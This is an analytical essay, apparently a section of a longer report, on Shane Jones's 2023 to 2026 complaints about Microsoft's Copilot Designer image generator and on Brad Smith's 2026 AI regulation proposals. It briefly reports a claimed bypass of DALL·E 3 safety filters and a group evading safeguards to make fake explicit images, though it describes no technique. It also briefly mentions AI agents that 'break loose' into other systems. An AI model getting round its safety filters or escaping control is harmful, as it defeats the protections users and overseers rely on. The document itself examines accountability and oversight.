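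The growth in staff fits less well with the view that voluntary ethics simply collapsed under commercial pressure, which should have led Microsoft to cut the whole programme. The job losses across the company also offer a more ordinary explanation for the March decision, since managers looking for savings tend to pick small teams whose work seems to overlap with another team's. Blackman himself described a company that held back, Amazon, which abandoned a recruitment tool after trying and failing for two years to stop it from marking down women's résumés. However, that tool was for Amazon's own hiring, with much less revenue at stake than a new search engine.

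The evidence therefore supports a narrower argument, that Microsoft kept paying for ethics work but, when speed became urgent, broke up the group best placed to question a design from outside the product team. The October reorganisation is better evidence of this than the March layoff, because it removed most of the team and there is a recording of the explanation given for it.

This also strengthens Smith's case for regulation, since firms with less money and fewer public promises than Microsoft are unlikely to do better on their own. In his written testimony, Smith called the voluntary White House commitments and the federal risk framework "a strong foundation" but said laws were still needed to build on them.

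His proposals would have done little for the artists in the memo, though. Viewers can learn from a label that an image is AI-generated, but labelling does not stop anyone from imitating a living painter. Hartzog wanted lawmakers to hold developers accountable for their design choices, which would address the problem more directly. Under such a rule, a warning that the company ignored could be used against it in court. That would give managers a reason to act on memos like this one, but it could also discourage them from employing people to write such memos.

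## Shane Jones's complaints about Copilot Designer, 2023 to 2026

Nine months after Microsoft eliminated the Ethics and Society team, Shane Jones, an engineer in another part of the company, began warning about the image generator that the team had criticised in its 2022 memo. Microsoft had launched the tool as Bing Image Creator, but by early 2024 it was called Copilot Designer and ran on DALL·E 3, which OpenAI had released in October 2023. O'Brien reports in *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*, an Associated Press story, that Jones worked on AI products for Microsoft's retail customers. Jones tested the image generator on his own initiative.

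Most of the details come from Jones himself. He set them out in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, and attached copies of what he had written earlier.

### The letter on LinkedIn

In early December 2023 Jones found a weakness in DALL·E 3 that, he said, let him get around some of the filters meant to stop harmful images. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI himself, and he did. After more testing he decided that the problems went beyond this weakness. On the morning of 14 December he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He urged the directors to suspend DALL·E 3 everywhere and review how OpenAI had built it, starting with the training data, and said the model would probably need retraining. He wrote that the weakness was still there that morning.

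Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, so Jones promptly told his managers about the letter. His own manager then told him that CELA, the legal department under Smith, demanded that he delete it immediately and that the lawyers would email their reasons. Jones deleted the post. He says that the email never came, that CELA ignored his requests to talk, and that he never learned whether Microsoft had passed his letter to OpenAI's directors.

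Both companies disputed the technical claim. In January 2024 they told the news site GeekWire that they had investigated Jones's report and that his technique did not bypass their safety systems. Microsoft added that a senior product leader had shared his feedback with OpenAI, and that it had wanted to check his concerns before he made them public. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the details of the technique. Much of what Jones later complained about did not require any special technique.

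A company has ordinary reasons to object when an employee announces an unfixed weakness in a partner's product, even if, like Jones, he does not explain how to exploit it. Microsoft could have explained those reasons in a short email. If Jones's account is right, CELA gave an engineer an urgent order about a safety warning and then refused to explain it, which is poor conduct for a department whose head was asking the industry for openness. Jones's letters do not mention Smith, and there is no evidence that Smith knew of the order.

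Jones later asked Microsoft's board to investigate whether CELA had interfered with the duty of OpenAI's directors to follow their charter, which puts humanity's interests first. The question was reasonable, but his evidence doesn't settle it. OpenAI already had his technical report, and removing his letter from LinkedIn would not by itself have kept it from the people it was addressed to.

### Letters to officials and a post to colleagues

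On 30 January 2024, Jones wrote to Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith, and the then attorney general of Washington state, Bob Ferguson. Microsoft has its headquarters in the state. A week earlier, the news site 404 Media had reported on explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift, allegedly made by an online group known for getting around the safeguards on tools such as Microsoft's. Jones wrote that this was the kind of abuse he had feared, though he did not show that the group had used the weakness he found.

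Jones asked the officials to look into the risks of image generators and how the companies behind them were run. He also wanted the government to create a system for reporting and tracking specific AI risks, and to assure employees that they could speak up without retaliation. In February he met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

Smith addressed the same news on 13 February in a post titled *Combating abusive AI-generated content*. He described six areas of work: stronger safety features in products, labels and watermarks that show where an image came from, removing abusive material from Microsoft's services, cooperation with other companies and governments, new laws, and public education. The safety features included red teaming, blocking abusive prompts and quickly banning people who abused the system.

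The next day Jones published a post on an internal channel for reaching senior leaders, where it received more than 70,000 views. He asked Microsoft to temporarily take Copilot Designer off the market and quoted Satya Nadella's words, "we have to act".

Smith was mainly concerned with people who set out to misuse image generators. His measures suited the Swift case, in which somebody worked to get the harmful picture, but were less suited to the first example in Jones's post, in which the user had done nothing wrong.

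### Sexualised images from harmless prompts

When Jones typed only "car accident", Copilot Designer produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car, and several of women in lingerie sitting on a car or walking in front of one. In a letter on 6 March to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, he called such unrequested content one of the product's most worrying risks. He also listed other categories, including political bias, underage drinking and drug use, conspiracy theories and the misuse of trademarks.

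OpenAI had disclosed a closely related tendency on 3 October 2023 in its system card for DALL·E 3, a document on the model's risks and testing. OpenAI wrote that some harmless prompts "could occasionally lead DALL·E-early to generate suggestive or borderline racy content", particularly in images of women. Jones argued that this showed both companies had known about the problem before the release. The card is good evidence that they knew of the risk, but this passage describes an early version of the model, so it does not show on its own that the fault remained in what Microsoft shipped.

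As evidence, Jones gave the board a link to more than 200 pictures. CNBC, which broke the story of his letters, tried the tool and replicated his results, according to Nover's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot*. The images included sexualised women in violent scenes, teenagers with assault rifles, and demons alongside terms related to abortion rights. In a further test, described in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, the reporter found fewer guardrails than on some competing tools and got pictures of Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking or taking drugs.

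The evidence shows that an ordinary user could come across a bad image, but not how likely that was. Jones wrote that the sexualised women appeared in "some of the pictures", and 200 bad images could come from 2,000 attempts or from 200,000.

Jones also told O'Brien that ChatGPT would not produce the same harmful images, although it used the same OpenAI model. He said the "core issue" was in the model, but each company added its own safeguards, and OpenAI's already addressed many of the faults he had found in Copilot Designer. This weakens his December demand that DALL·E 3 be suspended in OpenAI's products as well, but it strengthens his complaint against Microsoft because, if he was right, Microsoft's closest partner was already using better safeguards.

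OpenAI had already published its card, so the Copilot Designer team had a specific tendency to look for in the Responsible AI Standard's required tests for demeaning output. The team's evaluation is internal, so outsiders cannot tell whether it missed the problem or judged it small enough to accept.

### A product rated for everyone

Jones also accused Microsoft of marketing the tool as safe for all ages while knowing it was not. Its Android app was rated "E for Everyone", and Microsoft had just advertised Copilot during the Super Bowl with the line "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." Jones had first asked the company to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards. When Microsoft refused, he suggested adding warnings to the product and changing the app's rating to "Mature 17+". He wrote that the company did neither.

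Some of Jones's wording is too strong. The Super Bowl advertisement was for Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant, and rating an app as open to children is different from marketing it to them. The rating still matters, because parents and teachers use it to decide what a child may install. Jones told Khan that he was particularly concerned about adults who recommended the tool for school projects, and he asked the FTC to help educate them about the risks.

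This charge is the hardest for Microsoft to answer. Retraining an image model is expensive and may not work, and withdrawing a popular product has a commercial cost. Changing an age rating costs little by comparison, though it would have lost the company some young users. Microsoft had also already promised disclosure in its Standard. OpenAI's system card was not an adequate substitute, because few parents will read another company's technical document before letting a child make pictures.

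Jones compared Microsoft unfavourably with Google, which had suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people within the previous two weeks. Gemini had a different problem, which included depicting people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. The comparison shows only that a large company could quickly withdraw part of an image generator when it wanted to.

### Five people behind an email address

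The third charge concerns Smith most directly because it is about the Office of Responsible AI, whose head reports to him. Employees could email concerns to the office, at an address that Jones found forwarded messages to five people. Senders received no tracking number or promised response time, and as far as he could tell nobody monitored the address around the clock. He knew of no system at Microsoft that tracked responsible AI reports from arrival to resolution.

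He also met a senior leader for Copilot Designer, who told him that the Office did not forward reports about the product to the people who made it. If so, an employee could follow the instructions and still not reach anyone able to fix the fault. The statement is second-hand, and the leader may have meant that the Office did not routinely forward reports.

Jones wanted Microsoft to have the same kind of reporting tools, training and response team for AI that it had for cybersecurity. He also asked the board for an independent review of the reporting process. The comparison with cybersecurity is fair, since the company had chosen to build such a system there and knew how to run it.

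Microsoft disagreed. It told O'Brien that it appreciated Jones's "effort in studying and testing our latest technology" and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". Roth reports in *Microsoft AI engineer warns FTC about Copilot Designer safety concerns* that the company also said it had arranged meetings for Jones with product leaders and the Office of Responsible AI to review his reports.

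The meetings count in Microsoft's favour, because they show that managers listened to him. But the recommendation is an odd reply to someone who had already reported to the Office, met the product's leaders and posted to the whole company. He was complaining that the channels he had used had not worked. Microsoft could have rebutted him with a log showing when each report arrived, who assessed it and what they decided, but by his account no such log existed.

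### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft changed the product within two days of the letters of 6 March. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), citing CNBC, reported that the tool now blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. It also refused to depict children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Jones had complained internally about the rifle images on 14 February, writing that he had reported them before.

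As with the Bing Chat fix, engineers acted quickly once the press had the story, and their method was similarly limited. Blocking a phrase prevents some bad results but does not change what the model tends to draw, and it also stops people who want a harmless picture for a debate about abortion. It can do little about "car accident", because the phrase has ordinary uses. After the changes, Copilot Designer could still produce violent crash scenes and Disney characters.

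A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was adding controls to "strengthen our safety filters and mitigate misuse of the system", according to Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts*. Like Smith's February post, the statement emphasized misuse. Neither it nor the statement to the Associated Press, as quoted, addressed the age rating.

Microsoft wrote in its 2026 transparency report that it had formalised incident response playbooks on 13 topics in 2025. It now has severity levels for harmful content as well as for security flaws, and it is developing internal tools that let product teams and leaders see incident data together. This is close to the model Jones had recommended. In its account of its updated whistleblower policy, Microsoft does not credit him or say whether an employee who reports a harmful image now gets a tracking number or an answer by a fixed date.

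Microsoft has also built its own image model, MAI-Image-2, into Bing Image Creator, and says it applied safety measures at each stage from development to the finished application. Jones had argued in December 2023 that filters added after training were not enough. With its own model, Microsoft can also address faults during training, and it can less easily refer complaints to OpenAI.

### What became of the complaints

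The FTC confirmed on 6 March 2024 that it had received Jones's letter and declined to comment further. Whether it opened an inquiry is unknown. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way.

Less is known about the others. Jones described no reply from Ferguson, who left the attorney general's office in January 2025 to become governor. Senate staff met Jones and took documents from him, but the coverage of his complaints mentions no later hearing or report. He had asked the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, then chaired by Penny Pritzker, for two independent investigations and the review of reporting. There is no public sign that the committee ordered any of them. Microsoft says its responsible AI leaders regularly meet this committee, so its members could have asked about his claims.

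It is also unclear whether Jones still works at Microsoft. He was an employee when he wrote to the board. He accused the company of trying to silence him, but his letters do not allege that it demoted or disciplined him.

### Smith's proposals of October 2026

Smith returned to regulation in a BBC podcast released on 11 October 2026. "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," he said, adding that inspectors check every carton of milk. He made three proposals, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*:

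- A safety brake for any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, with controls held both by the company running the model and in the cloud infrastructure beneath it.
- A legal duty to write incident reports, so that when AI agents "break loose" and enter someone's computer systems, the victim finds out.
- Government evaluators who would sign off the most advanced models before release. Smith called this the most important of the three.

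The last proposal continues Smith's 2023 call for licensing, and the brake now extends to autonomous devices. He also said that voluntary pledges were no longer enough. Two days later in Dublin, he told reporters that companies needed to "step up and do more", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). These remarks followed a series of security incidents during the testing of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

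Smith's 2026 proposal for "incident reports" would extend the rule for data breaches, under which a company tells the people whose information it has lost. Jones instead wanted Microsoft to track what its own employees reported, and the government to track AI risks more widely. Nobody would receive a report under Smith's rule about a picture of a half-dressed woman beside a wrecked car, because it involves no break-in. Microsoft could therefore support the 2026 proposal sincerely and still run a poor system for internal complaints. Smith's 2023 plan came nearer to what Jones wanted, because it would have required licensed developers to tell the government about problems after release.

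Government sign-off might not have caught the fault either. Evaluators who approve models examine the model itself, and Jones said the same model behaved better in ChatGPT than in Copilot Designer. To catch the fault, they would have had to test the finished product and consider sexualised images serious enough to delay it. Consumer protection law, which the FTC already enforces, is better suited to a dispute over age ratings and warnings.

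Smith wants Britain to lead on the new rules because he considers its AI Security Institute the best in the world at testing models. The institute gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements and has a collaboration agreement with Microsoft. Britain's AI minister said the government would consider regulating advanced models if the current system proved insufficient, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*.

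Reuters also described a debate about why some executives want AI development to slow down. Sceptics suspect them of trying to protect their companies' lead, forestall a wider government backlash or slow their runaway spending. That suspicion concerned the industry in general, and the story does not mention Jones or Bing Chat. Smith proposed safety rules, which a company can support without wanting anyone to slow down.
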